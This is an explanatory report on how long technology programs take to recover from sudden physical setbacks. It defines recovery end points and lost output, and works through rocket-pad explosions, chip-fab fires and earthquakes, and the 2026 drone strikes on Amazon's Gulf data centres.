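# How long technology programs take to recover from sudden physical setbacks

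## What counts as recovering from a physical setback

A physical setback is a sudden event that destroys or disables the equipment, sites or supplies a technology program depends on. The usual kinds are factory fires, earthquakes, explosions, reactor accidents and military strikes. Recovery time is the time from the setback to a stated end point, such as the day production restarts or the day it returns to its old level. One event can therefore have several accurate recovery times, depending on the end point.

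On 1 September 2016 a Falcon 9 rocket exploded on its launch pad at Cape Canaveral, Florida. The accident grounded its operator, SpaceX, for more than four months (IBTimes UK, *SpaceX to launch next resupply mission to ISS*). The pad was out of use for fifteen months, until a launch on 15 December 2017 (AmericaSpace, *SpaceX Launches Fourth Dragon of 2017, Nails 20th Landing with CRS-13 Mission*, 2017). But SpaceX began rebuilding only in February 2017, once a second Florida pad could take over its launches (Spaceflight101, *"Sooty" Falcon 9 Lifts Flight-Proven Dragon into Orbit*), so construction took about ten months. The four months would matter to a satellite owner waiting for a launch, and the ten months to an engineer estimating how long it takes to replace a pad.

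### End points, and whose recovery

Restart means the first output, flight or service after the setback, at any level. Full recovery means output has returned to its level just before the setback. Return to trend means output or performance has reached the level it would have had without the setback.

Restart is the easiest of these milestones to date because it is a single event. It is also the least informative, since a factory has restarted once it ships one box. Dating full recovery requires records of output from before and after the setback, and a decision about which earlier period to compare with. For a young program, that comparison may be close to meaningless because there is too little earlier output to set a baseline. Blue Origin's large rocket, New Glenn, had flown only three times (EconoTimes, *Blue Origin Targets January 2027 for Next New Glenn Flight, Reuters Reports*, 2026)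 when one exploded on its Florida pad during an engine test on 28 May 2026.

Return to trend is the hardest to measure, because nobody observes how output would have developed without the damage. Engineers use a similar idea for power grids and other networks. *Network resilience* (2020) describes a measure based on the area between the actual and target performance curves. For a technology program, analysts usually estimate the target from past growth or from similar programs that escaped damage. With the same data, an analyst who assumes faster growth will find a longer recovery.

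Recovery time also depends on whether one means the site, which is the damaged place; the program, which is the organisation's whole effort; or the field, which is everyone working on the technology. SpaceX's program recovered long before its site did. New Glenn's program stopped along with its site because Blue Origin had no other working pad for the rocket, which was due to carry 48 satellites for Amazon's internet network a few days later. The field carried on, and Amazon turned to United Launch Alliance and Arianespace, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *蓝色起源新格伦火箭因发射台重建延误复飞推迟至2027年1月* (2026), citing CNBC, though the delay still slowed the building of its network. If many programs buy an essential part from one plant and have no stock of it, however, none of them can recover until the plant does.

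### The recovery curve and lost output

A recovery curve is a graph of output over time, with the level just before the setback set at 1. The line stays at 1 until the setback, drops, stays low while people clear debris and wait for parts, and then climbs. Q(t) is the height of the line at time t, so a Q of 0.4 means output is at 40 percent of its level just before the setback.

Engineers call this a resilience curve. *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces it to 2003 work on earthquakes by Bruneau and colleagues. Researchers have since derived many measures from these curves. *Causal resilience curves* (2023), a study of disruptions to metro services, sorts them into four groups: the size of the loss at a given moment, the time between two milestones, the area between the curve and normal service, and the speed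 of the fall or the climb. Recovery time belongs to the second group, but conventions for measuring it differ. In the metro study, recovery starts at the lowest point of the curve and may end at either full or partial restoration. Starting there instead of at the onset of the disruption makes little difference for an explosion, which does its damage in seconds, but a large difference for a supply shortage whose effects build slowly.

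The area gives the lost output, L:

$$L = \int_0^T \bigl(1 - Q(t)\bigr)\,dt$$

The setback happens at time 0, and T is when counting stops. If t is in weeks, L is in weeks of normal production. *Distribution Systems Hardening against Natural Disasters* (2017), on electricity networks, uses the same area and informally calls it "aggregate harm". The review *Recent Advances in Resilient Multi-Energy Systems Against Climate Change* (2026) notes that such area measures are common in the engineering literature.

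A hypothetical plant produces nothing for 4 weeks and then climbs evenly to full output over the next 8. Q is 0 for the first 4 weeks, so the plant loses 4 weeks of output. Q averages one half over the next 8 weeks, so the plant loses another 4 weeks of output. It restarts at the end of week 4, recovers fully at the end of week 12, and loses 8 weeks of output in total.

Recovery time and lost output can rank events in opposite orders, as two more invented plants show.

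| Invented plant | Restart | Full recovery | Lost output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing for 4 weeks, then an even climb over 8 | Week 4 | Week 12 | 8 weeks |
| Nothing for 8 weeks, then full output at once | Week 8 | Week 8 | 8 weeks |
| Nothing for 4 weeks, then 95 percent until week 52, then full output | Week 4 | Week 52 | 6.4 weeks |

The plant in the last row takes more than four times as long to recover fully as the one in the first row, but it loses less. Something like this would happen if one machine in twenty had to wait a year for a replacement part. A headline that gave the plant's recovery time as a year would be correct, but it would badly mislead readers about how much the plant lost.

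The simplest version of the curve is the resilience triangle, in which output drops at once and immediately starts to recover in a straight line. For the first plant, with a drop to zero and full recovery in week 12, the triangle gives a loss of 6 weeks. The actual loss is 8 weeks, because the triangle leaves out the 4 weeks when the plant was idle. *Unraveling Fundamental Properties* criticises the triangle as one-size-fits-all, and adds that a shortage of curves measured from real events has held back efforts to predict recoveries. Idle time can be a large part of a real recovery. SpaceX's wrecked pad was on lockdown after the explosion, and five months passed before rebuilding began.

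The comparisons so far measure the plant against its output before the setback. Suppose the plant had also been growing, adding 1 percent of its pre-setback output every week. Without the setback, its output would have reached 1.12 by week 12, but it is only 1.00. If the plant now resumes its old growth, it has fully recovered its earlier output but will stay 0.12 below the trend permanently. Measured against the trend, it has lost about 8.7 weeks of pre-setback output by week 12, and it loses another 0.12 weeks' worth every week after that. After about 73 more weeks, the losses since week 12 exceed the losses up to that point.

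The plant could instead keep increasing output past its old level at the pace of its repair, in which case it would reach the trend line at about week 13. Or it may have no trend to catch up with and run extra shifts. Output 10 percent above the old level for 80 weeks would make up the whole 8-week loss. The formula counts this extra output against the loss because 1 − Q(t) is negative whenever output exceeds the old level. The measured loss can therefore be large or zero, depending on whether T falls before or after the plant has caught up.

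### Weaknesses of the case record

A single curve cannot distinguish a bad accident from a bad repair. *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024) describes the curve as the combined observable result of a disruptive event and the system's response to it. Some researchers therefore study sets of curves. For technology programs, that means collecting many cases, but very few exist for some kinds of damage.

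An analyst whom GeekWire interviewed after the New Glenn explosion said that a rocket failure alone would usually ground a rocket for three to six months. For the wrecked pad, the analyst could point only to SpaceX's experience in 2016, which The Jerusalem Post also cited. That precedent is not a close match, because SpaceX had other pads and could leave the damaged one alone for months, while Blue Origin had only one working pad and good reason to start clearing it at once.

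Published accounts overrepresent severe damage. Major disasters produce inquiries, books and news reports, while a fire that stops one production line for three days may be recorded only in a maintenance log. A collection built from these accounts will therefore overstate how long a typical setback lasts.

Abandoned programs distort the picture in the other direction. Suppose ten plants are damaged, six reopen after a year on average, and the owners close the other four for good. The average recovery time calculated from reopening dates is one year, but it leaves out the four plants with the worst outcome. The owner of an abandoned plant may also have been looking for a reason to close it. If a plant was already losing money, a fire only partly explains why it closed.

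Some programs have not yet recovered when the data are gathered. By 5 December 2026, for example, New Glenn had gone more than six months without a flight since the explosion, so its restart time is known only to be longer than that. Leaving out such cases makes recovery look faster than it is, because slow recoveries are more likely to be unfinished. Using the operator's target date is hardly better, because targets can change. Blue Origin's had already moved from the end of 2026 to January 2027, a slip of about ten days according to a person quoted by CNBC. Statisticians call these cases censored and have methods for pooling them with finished ones using the known minimum. The starting date for New Glenn is also debatable, because it had already stopped flying after a failure on 19 April put a satellite into the wrong orbit.

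Operators also choose which date to call recovery, and they have customers to reassure. SpaceX test-fired a rocket on its rebuilt pad on 6 December 2017. Based on that test, AmericaSpace's *SpaceX Says New Improved SLC-40 Ready for Launches Again* (2017) described the pad as back in operation, nine days before the first launch from it. The gap between a factory's first test run and normal shipments can be much longer.

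Outsiders' estimates of recovery time are not always better than the company's own. On 1 June 2026 Blue Origin's chief executive, Dave Limp, wrote, "We will fly again before the end of this year" (Blue Origin, *GS1-3 Hotfire Updates*, 2026). The head of NASA, Jared Isaacman, thought the launch complex might not return to service until 2028, according to a news item from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, *Isaacman Says Blue Origin Launch Complex May Not Return to Service* (2026). A few weeks later he was much more hopeful, Spaceflight Now reported in *Blue Origin outlines return to flight logistics for its New Glenn rockets*. If the January date holds, Limp's estimate will have been wrong by weeks and Isaacman's first estimate by a year or more.

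Both rebuilt pads also differ from the originals. Blue Origin is moving to a design in which a crane lifts the rocket upright, partly to avoid replacing a large vehicle that the explosion ruined. SpaceX spent $50 million on repairs and improvements combined, and hoped afterwards to launch as often as once a week. Some of its ten months of work went into improving the pad, and it is unclear from the published dates how much sooner repairs alone would have finished.

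### Why the question matters for AI, and the evidence available

AI development depends on chips made in a few factories and run in very large data centres, so a single fire or strike could affect the whole field. Losing a chip factory would cut the supply of new chips but leave the installed compute (the chips already running) in place, while losing a data centre would remove installed compute at once but leave chip production unaffected. An estimate that a disaster would "set AI back by a year" means little unless its author defines the end point of the recovery and says whether the year applies to one company or to everyone.

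No one has yet seen the AI field recover from a loss on that scale, so most of the evidence has to come from other fields. Chipmakers and data-centre operators issue detailed, dated notices after fires and power cuts, but they have a stake in how these events are reported. Launch logs and reactor operating records leave less room for interpretation because they record plain facts, such as whether a rocket flew on a given day, but they are much better for dating a restart than for measuring lost progress. For plants that an enemy bombed or sabotaged, there are damage assessments, but analysts often have to write them before they can inspect the site, and sometimes on behalf of the side that did the bombing.

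Statistical studies that compare damaged cities, firms and industries with undamaged ones come closest to testing for a return to trend, though few of them concern advanced technology. Models of a chip shortage and forecasts of AI timelines deal with AI directly, but they describe events that have not happened. Their results depend on assumptions about how fast factories reopen and how well researchers manage with less compute. Past cases can check the first assumption much better than the second.

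## Chip factories after fires, earthquakes and power cuts

A fire that damages only a few machines can stop an entire chip factory, or fab. Fabs build chips on thin silicon discs called wafers, in hundreds of steps that add, pattern and remove layers of material. Each wafer passes through many kinds of machine, which the industry calls tools, and returns to some of them repeatedly. If a fire disables every tool that can do one of the steps, no wafer gets past that step and the rest of the fab soon runs out of work.

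### How a fab stops and restarts

Most chipmaking happens in a clean room, where the air is filtered and the temperature and humidity are kept steady, because a single particle in the wrong place can spoil a chip. Soot from a fire spreads much further than the flames. After a 2021 fire at the Naka factory of Renesas, a Japanese maker of chips for cars and industrial equipment, crews had to clean the clean room's floor, the space beneath it, the walls and the space above the ceiling, and then replace the air filters, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 5* (2021). A power cut can also contaminate a clean room, because it stops the air handling.

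Damaged tools usually delay a fab's recovery longer than contaminated cleanrooms do. Only a few manufacturers make each type of tool, and a replacement can take months to arrive. Installation normally takes another four to six weeks (Kuo, 2013, *SK Hynix's Wuxi Fab to Recover Fully from Fire Damage*).

Even undamaged tools must be checked, or requalified, before they can process wafers for customers. NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, described this process after a winter storm cut off power to its two fabs in Austin, Texas, on 15 February 2021. Staff had to power up just under 1,000 tools in each fab, look for damage and measure stray particles a thousandth as wide as a hair. The cold had also burst copper pipes, and workers cut through the roof to lift out ruined air-handling units by crane. Utilities came back in late February, but in mid-March staff were still checking that the buildings were safe.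 A planned shutdown of one NXP fab takes about a week and the restart takes two more, but the storm left no time to prepare.

A wafer spends weeks or months in the factory, so shipments recover later than production. Renesas restarted mass production at its Naka factory in June 2011, after an earthquake, but did not expect to ship the factory's products again until the end of August (Renesas, 2011). The same lag lets some shipments continue after production stops. Shortly after the earthquake, Renesas estimated that finished stock and part-made goods would cover about 70 percent of the Naka orders due by the end of May.

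For a fab, then, a restart normally means that wafers are moving through the line again. The first shipment may be months away.

### The Naka fire of 2021, date by date

The 2021 fire at Renesas' Naka factory is unusually well documented because the company issued ten notices about it. The fire broke out at 2:47 a.m. on 19 March on the first floor of the N3 building, and firefighters put it out by 8:12 a.m., according to Renesas' *Notice Regarding the Semiconductor Manufacturing Factory (Naka Factory) Fire* (2021). It started when a plating tool ignited after an electrical overcurrent. *UPDATE 2* (2021) reports that the fire burned about 600 square metres (5 percent of the clean room) and 11 tools (about 2 percent of those in the building).

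The building stood, but the fire at Renesas also damaged the pure-water supply and the air conditioning. The second floor was undamaged but could not run, because making a chip required both floors. In *UPDATE 3* (2021), dated 21 March, Renesas said it aimed to restart production within a month.

By 30 March inspectors had found 12 more affected tools, bringing the total to 23. Renesas expected 11 replacements to arrive in April and warned that some might not come until after June. It forecast in *UPDATE 4* (2021) that the clean room would be ready by about mid-April and that shipments would return to normal about 100 days after the fire if every necessary tool arrived by the end of April.

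Renesas's clean room restarted at 9 p.m. on 9 April, and production resumed on 17 April at just under 10 percent of its previous capacity. Two days later, in *UPDATE 6* (2021), Renesas set targets of 30 percent by the end of that week, 50 percent by the end of April and 100 percent by the end of May. It had secured 17 tools for April and could do without four of the others for the time being, partly because the new tools were faster than the ones they replaced.

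The Renesas plant had regained only 88 percent of its capacity by the end of May. The last tool it needed, a polishing machine, arrived on 27 May and still had to be set up, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 9* (2021). The plant returned to full capacity on the evening of 24 June, according to *UPDATE 10* (2021), 97 days after the fire and four weeks after the machine arrived.

| Milestone | Forecast | Date of forecast | Outcome |
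|---|---|---|---|
| Clean room running | About mid-April | 30 March | 9 April (day 21) |
| Production restarts | Within a month | 21 March | 17 April (day 29) |
| Full capacity | End of May | 19 April | 24 June (day 97) |
| Full shipments | About 27 June (day 100) | 30 March | Expected around the third week of July (about day 120) |

Renesas met or beat its forecasts for cleaning and restarting, which its own staff and contractors largely controlled, but missed the forecasts that depended on toolmakers.

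The recovery curve gives an estimate of lost output. Renesas published capacity figures for only a few dates, so the estimate assumes that capacity rose in a straight line between them.

| Period | Days | Average share of capacity missing | Days of full output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March to 17 April | 29 | 100% | 29 |
| 17 April to 31 May | 44 | 51% | 22.4 |
| 31 May to 24 June | 24 | 6% | 1.4 |
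| Total | 97 | | About 53 |

Counting the restart as zero capacity instead of 10 percent raises the total loss to about 55 days of output. If Renesas met its two April targets, the total falls to about 49. Either way, the building lost a little over half the output that the headline figure of 97 days implies. More than half of that loss came before the restart, when the building made nothing.

Customers lost less than this. About two-thirds of N3's products could technically come from other Renesas factories or from outside manufacturers. At first a worldwide chip shortage left those factories little room for them, but by 19 April Renesas expected to replace 98 percent of two months' output for the products it could outsource. About three-quarters of the wafers in production also survived the fire. In *UPDATE 8* (2021), the company put the loss in operating profit at about 23.9 billion yen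 for the first half of the year.

### Longer stoppages

The same factory, Naka, took longer to restart after the Tohoku earthquake of 11 March 2011. The earthquake stopped eight Renesas factories, and two weeks later only Naka was still shut because of earthquake damage, according to a Renesas statement at the time. A damaged substation left it short of power. After inspecting the site, the company's president announced that production would resume in July, but mass production restarted on 1 June on the 200-millimetre wafer line and on 6 June on the 300-millimetre line, 82 and 87 days after the earthquake.

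Renesas had expected that by the end of July it would be putting as many wafers into the lines as before the earthquake. It first forecast that supply, including chips from other factories and outside manufacturers, would return to its old level by the end of October. On 10 June, Renesas (2011) moved that forecast up to the end of September, crediting help from other firms. The forecasts for Naka improved in 2011 and worsened in 2021, so forecasts for even a single site can err in either direction.

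On 4 September 2013, a fire broke out at the Wuxi, China, plant of SK Hynix, a South Korean memory-chip maker. The company's first assessment was far too optimistic. It said the fire had not damaged its fabrication equipment and that supply "would not be materially affected" (De Maesschalck, 2013, *SK Hynix plant to resume operations soon*). *China fire rattles world chip supply chain* (2013) reported that partial production resumed three days after the fire.

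Nine days after the fire, the market research firm DRAMeXchange gave a much worse account in *Major Fire Damages Wear Down SK Hynix's Wafer Plant* (2013). Smoke and the loss of power had contaminated the clean room. DRAMeXchange expected the plant to keep at least half its capacity because its twin clean rooms could work independently, but estimated that repairs would take three to six months.

Even the expectation of half capacity was too optimistic. In December, Kuo put the plant's capacity at 30,000 wafers a month in October and 70,000 in November, compared with the normal 130,000. SK Hynix was aiming for 100,000 in December and full capacity in January. If the plant made nothing for the rest of September, as Kuo's account of a month-long halt implies, it lost roughly 300,000 wafers by the end of December, or 2.3 months of normal production. If it ran at half capacity in September, it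 lost about 250,000.

In December, Kuo expected the plant to reach full capacity by mid-January. Even if it did, Kuo did not expect normal output until early March, six months after the fire, because wafers take a long time to pass through the plant. By 28 January, the expected date for normal production was the end of the month, according to *SK Hynix Q4 net profit hit by plant fire* (2014).

SK Hynix's recovery differed from the Wuxi plant's because the company could use its other fabs. It switched a Korean fab from NAND, a storage memory, to DRAM, computers' main working memory, and moved tools from another NAND fab to Wuxi. Part of the loss therefore fell on NAND, which Wuxi did not make. Global DRAM supply still dropped by a tenth in a single month, and Kuo reported a price rise of nearly 20 percent.

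The damage was much worse at the Nobeoka plant of Asahi Kasei Microdevices, a Japanese maker of chips for audio equipment. The fire began on 20 October 2020 and took three days to put out, according to Evertiq's *Semiconductor fab ravished by fire for more than three days* (2020). Part of the structure collapsed, and the ceiling of the fifth floor came down. The company began clearing that floor only in mid-April 2021, after police and firefighters had agreed, according to Evertiq's *Clean-up started at fire damaged AKM's Nobeoka plant* (2021). Asahi Kasei thus took almost six months to start removing debris, while Renesas had a line working again less than a month after its fire.

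The chip distributor Fusion Worldwide (2020) gave an expected reopening date of March 2022, 17 months after the fire. It also reported that Asahi Kasei had told customers to switch to other products and was looking for outside manufacturers. Customers that redesign their equipment around another company's chip may never come back, even if the fab is rebuilt. Nobeoka's recovery time is unknown, but it was at least about six months.

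### Power cuts and earthquakes

Samsung's fab in Austin lost power, without a fire, in the same storm as NXP's. The city's electricity provider asked large users to shut down in the week of 15 February 2021, and Samsung's power returned on 20 February. Production came close to normal only in late March, according to KVUE's *Samsung's Austin semiconductor back in action after February freeze*. Less than a week without power therefore led to about five weeks of disruption. Data Center Dynamics put the damage at 71,000 wafers and 300 to 400 billion won ($270 million to $360 million). A Samsung executive told investors that the company had warning of the cut and time to prepare, according to ChannelNews' *Texas Power and Water Outages Cost Samsung Over $347 Million*.

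Taiwan's fabs recovered faster from a similar loss of power after a large earthquake on 21 September 1999. TSMC (1999), the largest contract chipmaker, said its buildings had withstood the shock and standby power had allowed an orderly shutdown. According to a company notice, about three days later it had a quarter of its normal electricity, enough to restart the exhausts and some of the air conditioning, and was rotating power among its machines to check them. TSMC reported that a week after the earthquake, 90 percent of its tools were available for production and it had scrapped about 28,000 wafers. It still set a record for quarterly unit sales, according to *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Ltd. Announces Third Quarter Results* (1999).

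UMC, a neighbouring chipmaker, initially estimated in *Initial Inspection Shows No Apparent Damage To Fabs After Earthquake* (1999) that it would reach full production three to five days after power returned. Backup power had kept its clean rooms clean and at the right temperature. Its main losses were glass parts, such as the quartz tubes inside furnaces, and less than 10 percent of the wafers in production. On 1 October, ten days after the earthquake, UMC (1999) announced a return to full output. It still expected to lose 25 percent of September's revenue and, even with the fabs running normally, 12.5 percent of October's, or about eleven days of sales in total.

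On 3 April 2024 a magnitude 7.2 earthquake shook Taiwan. More than 70 percent of TSMC's tools were back within 10 hours, and there was no power cut, according to Chen and Lin (2024), in *TSMC to recognize earthquake damage losses of NT$3 billion in 2Q24*. TrendForce's *TSMC to Recognize NTD 3 Billion Earthquake Loss* (2024) reported that all of them were back before the end of the third day. TSMC expected to make up most of the lost production within the quarter.

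A magnitude 6.4 earthquake on 21 January 2025 cost TSMC 5.3 billion Taiwan dollars after insurance, compared with 3 billion for the stronger earthquake in 2024. TrendForce's *TSMC Expects Q1 Revenue at Lower End of Guidance due to Earthquake* (2025) reported that production returned to normal within a few days. But TSMC had to scrap wafers, and it lowered its revenue forecast to the bottom of a range only about 3 percent wide (TSMC, 2025). A wafer that breaks near the end of production wastes weeks or months of work, so the financial loss can grow even when the tools restart quickly.

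Better preparation probably explains part of the difference between 1999 and 2024. In 1999 few Taiwanese contract chipmakers bolted down their machines, which could therefore slide or topple, according to Semiconductor Digest. Fortune (2024) reported that TSMC later anchored its equipment, added dampers that cut the shaking of its buildings by 15 to 20 percent, and installed an early warning system in 2015. Chipmakers were also lucky with the power supply in 2024.

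This record matters for AI because Taiwan makes an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the highest-end chips, according to a second Fortune article (2024), and lies near where two tectonic plates meet. TSMC acknowledges in its annual report that most of its plants are in areas prone to natural disasters. Apart from a war over the island, the danger is an earthquake that damages buildings or cuts power for weeks at several fabs at once. None of the three Taiwanese earthquakes did that to TSMC, so its recoveries within days are weak evidence of how quickly it would recover from one that did.

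Naka's recovery in 2011 is a closer guide. The plant took nearly three months to restart and more than six to restore supply. Recovery from a disaster in Taiwan could take longer. In 2021, up to about 1,600 outside helpers a day came to one building at Naka, but several damaged fabs in Taiwan would compete for the same engineers and order replacement tools from the same few manufacturers. TSMC's customers would also find much less capacity elsewhere for the most advanced chips than Renesas found for its car chips.

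### Incidents in 2026

The most serious fab accident of 2026 was a deadly explosion at Intel's Fab 28 in Israel. It shut the fab for two weeks and was projected to cost $600 million and disrupt server chip production for six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Deadly Intel Fab 28 explosion causes two-week shutdown*. If the projection holds, full recovery will take about twelve times as long as the shutdown. Memory chips were already scarce, so customers had little room to absorb the disruption.

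A second fire in less than two weeks forced thousands of workers to leave SK Hynix's campus in Cheongju, South Korea, according to *Second fire in less than two weeks disrupts SK Hynix's Cheongju chip* (Tsai, 2026). The campus includes M15X, a fab for the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. SemiMedia found no sign that a fire there had seriously disrupted output.

Fires outside the clean room were generally less harmful. In August a rooftop fire at Fab 3 of Vanguard, a Taiwanese contract chipmaker, damaged ducts but spared the clean room. The damage stopped all polishing at the fab, and another Vanguard fab took over that step, according to TrendForce's *Vanguard Fab3 Fire* (2026). Vanguard said that most of its lines were running normally and that it expected to reconnect the affected equipment within the week, Focus Taiwan reported.

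Setbacks at suppliers can also disrupt chip factories. GlobalWafers, which makes the blank wafers that fabs start from, had a fire at its plant in Novara, Italy, on 20 July. It announced a partial restart on 14 September, 56 days later and slightly ahead of schedule, according to Chen (2026), in *GlobalWafers partially resumes Italy plant, restarts EPI production*. Episil-Precision, a Taiwanese company that grows thin crystal layers on wafers, had a fire on 28 October in a plant with less than 10 percent of its capacity. It expected to restart the affected lines within two weeks, according to Huang (2026), in *Episil-Precision fire hits under 10% of capacity*. Fabs also need a steady supply of gases such as helium. A power cut at the gas supplier Linde interrupted production at TSMC's factory in Arizona, although the factory kept its own power, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms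 September power outage at Fab 21 in Arizona*.

### What separates days from months

| Case | Main damage | Production restart | Full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, April 2024 | Some tools, wafers in production | Within hours | Within 3 days (tools) |
| UMC, 1999 | Power cut, broken furnace tubes | Within 6 days | 10 days (production) |
| Samsung Austin, 2021 | Power and water cut | Not dated | About 5 weeks (production, near normal) |
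| Renesas Naka, 2021 | Soot, 23 tools | 29 days | 97 days (capacity) |
| SK Hynix Wuxi, 2013 | Smoke, tools | 3 days, partial | About 5 months (production, forecast) |
| Renesas Naka, 2011 | Tools, power supply | 82 days | More than 6 months (supply, forecast) |
| Asahi Kasei Nobeoka, 2020 | Collapsed structure | None in the first 6 months | Open case |

Recovery took days when clean rooms stayed clean and tools needed only checks or small parts. Contamination and tool replacement pushed it into months. Damage to the building can also delay the start of repairs for a long time, as it did at Nobeoka. The area burned is a poor guide to recovery time. The 2021 fire at Naka burned only 5 percent of the clean room, but the building lost about 53 days of output.

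Recovery time also depends on more than the length of the power cut. In 1999, UMC used backup power to maintain the temperature and humidity in its clean rooms. In 2021, NXP's tools in Austin were cold for a long time. This difference may explain much of the gap between the ten-day recovery in Hsinchu and the five-week recovery at Samsung, although Samsung did not publish a comparable account of its clean rooms. Fabs in 2021 also had more demanding processes to requalify than fabs in 1999.

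Spare capacity mostly protects customers. It did little to help repair the N3 building, but it let Renesas ship substitutes and SK Hynix move tools and production between fabs. It can also run out. Renesas lent capacity to Asahi Kasei after the Nobeoka fire, according to Evertiq's *Renesas steps up and lends capacity to AKM after the fire*, and five months later Renesas had a fire at its own factory.

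Urgency and outside help shortened some recoveries. Toolmakers agreed to try to install SK Hynix's new equipment in three weeks instead of the usual four to six. Renesas thanked toolmakers, material suppliers and builders for sending as many as 1,600 people a day. Even so, the last polishing machine did not reach Naka until 27 May. Weaker demand for Nobeoka's audio chips may have slowed its recovery, but Nobeoka was also by far the most damaged building in the table, so these cases cannot show how much of its delay came from demand.

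### What company notices can and cannot show

Company notices are good evidence for dates that many outsiders could check, such as the day a line restarted. They are weaker evidence for the extent of the damage, especially in the first days. SK Hynix's early denial of damage at Wuxi is the clearest example, and Renesas' count of affected tools doubled within ten days. In 1999 TSMC publicly corrected a press report in which its president had warned of a much longer disruption. The company said he had been describing a worst case without enough power, and its more optimistic account proved closer to the truth.

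Recovery figures also depend on what companies choose to measure. TSMC reported on 28 September 1999 that 90 percent of tools had been released for production, and forecast that wafer movements would reach 80 percent by the end of the month. Semiconductor Digest later reported that wafer production was at 90 percent on the eighth day. The magazine may have mistaken the tool figure for a production figure, which would make the recovery look faster than it was.

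A fab could announce full capacity while shipping fewer good chips than before, because capacity is a poor guide to yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Kuo noted in December 2013 that SK Hynix had not completely rebuilt the Wuxi clean room and that its yields might not return to their old level immediately. The notices can give a date for full recovery but not for a return to trend. Their dates can also be too general for a particular buyer. On 25 June 2021 Renesas forecast when shipments from N3 as a whole would recover, but added that the timing might differ by product.

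## Data centres and gas plants after fire and attack

Customers of a damaged data centre can often restart their websites and databases in another country within hours if they have copies stored elsewhere, whereas a half-made wafer is stuck in its fab. After drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Persian Gulf in March 2026, many customers were soon running again elsewhere, but the damaged sites had still not fully recovered nine months later.

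### The Gulf strikes

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out computing power and storage from groups of data centres that it calls regions. It opened a region in Bahrain in 2019 and another in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in 2022 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

At about 4:30 p.m. local time on 1 March 2026, something struck a data centre in the UAE and started a fire. The fire department shut off the building's power, including its generators. In its incident log, AWS (2026) first described a local power problem and later wrote that "objects" had struck the building. About 17 hours after the first strike, a second site in the UAE and one in Bahrain also lost power.

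Drones hit two AWS sites in the UAE directly and damaged the Bahrain site by striking nearby. AWS acknowledged the drone strikes about 36 hours after the first one, and Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) quoted the company's warning of a "prolonged" recovery. The strikes damaged structures and the power supply and started fires, and the water used to fight the fires did more harm. One site lost 14 racks of servers, according to internal reporting cited in Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*. Flooding and failed cooling affected other equipment. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility, saying that Amazon supported the US military.

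The company's forecasts for the UAE lengthened from hours to months.

| Time after the first strike | What AWS said about the UAE |
|---|---|
| Under 2 hours | Recovery "multiple hours away" |
| 26 hours | At least a day |
| 36 hours | Prolonged |
| 60 days (30 April) | Several months |
| 198 days (15 September) | One zone's data lost; next update "in the coming months" |

AWS made its early forecasts before staff could inspect the buildings, while it was waiting for permission to turn the power back on. The log contains little evidence that AWS misjudged the information it had then. Its estimate jumped once engineers knew that they had to repair buildings, cooling and power systems.

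After the first strike, Amazon confirmed a second disruption in Bahrain later in March, according to eWeek's *Iran Conflict Escalation Disrupts Amazon’s Middle East Cloud Operations*, and damage in April took the whole region offline. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore anything held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, thought further attacks on the company's Gulf sites likely. Unlike the owner of a building damaged by an accidental fire, the owner of one that may be attacked again has little reason to install new servers there.

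By 12 November neither region had fully recovered, and AWS had posted no newer notice about either. It was replacing the damaged UAE equipment and had promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027. Bahrain has had no restart since April. The UAE region never stopped completely, and on 30 April AWS said that some customers' systems there still worked normally, but full recovery will take more than eight months. The September notice listed the third UAE zone as affected, though AWS had described it as working normally in early March.

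### Why the backup design failed

AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are separate sites with their own power, cooling and security. They are far enough apart that one accident should not stop two of them, but close enough to exchange data quickly, according to Amazon's *AWS Launches Region in the United Arab Emirates*. The UAE region has three zones. Customers who run an application in several zones should hardly notice when one fails, and AWS reported that they hardly did after the first strike.

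The second strike broke the design in two ways, the first of which was a shortage of machines. If three zones each run at two-thirds of capacity, any two can take over the work of the third by running at full capacity, but one alone can do only half of the total work. In the UAE, customers were already waiting longer for some types of server after the first zone failed. After the second failed, nobody could start a new server anywhere in the region.

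The other problem was stored data. Amazon S3, the company's main storage service, spreads data over several zones so that the data can survive the total loss of one. A simplified version would store 5 and 7 in two zones and their sum, 12, in a third. Any two zones are enough to work out the missing number. With only the 12 left, nobody could tell whether the original numbers were 5 and 7 or 4 and 8.

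Within two days of the first strike, AWS had changed the S3 software so that customers could save new files and read them back. Many older files remained unavailable until engineers could repair the damaged sites. In September AWS was still trying to recover data spread across the UAE zones, but it had given up on data that existed only in the worst-hit zone.

Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, attributes the failure to the simultaneous loss of several sites. According to the log, the two UAE zones failed 17 hours apart, but AWS could not repair the first before the second failed, so both were down at once. Separate power and cooling protect against accidents, which rarely happen in two places at once. If each zone had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident in a given week, the chance that a particular pair would both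 fail that week would be one in a million. This calculation doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker can choose to hit both zones.

### How customers recovered

The business news outlet EnterpriseAM reported that the ride-hailing service Careem, the delivery service Talabat and the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay had outages or slow service but soon recovered. EnterpriseAM also lost its own website, which it moved to another AWS location, filling in missing data by hand from its local systems.

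AWS said in September that most customers had resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. Amazon had earlier said that "a large number" were running from other parts of the world. The company has an interest in saying so and gave no figures, but the named firms' recoveries fit its account.

Some customers moved less easily. On 2 March the software company Kong expected to move its services to Bahrain's two healthy zones within a few hours, according to its *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). The Bahrain region failed the next month, so anyone who had moved there and stayed would have had to move again. On 6 May the database company MongoDB told customers that their systems in Bahrain could not be moved and data held only there had no recovery option, according to its *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026).

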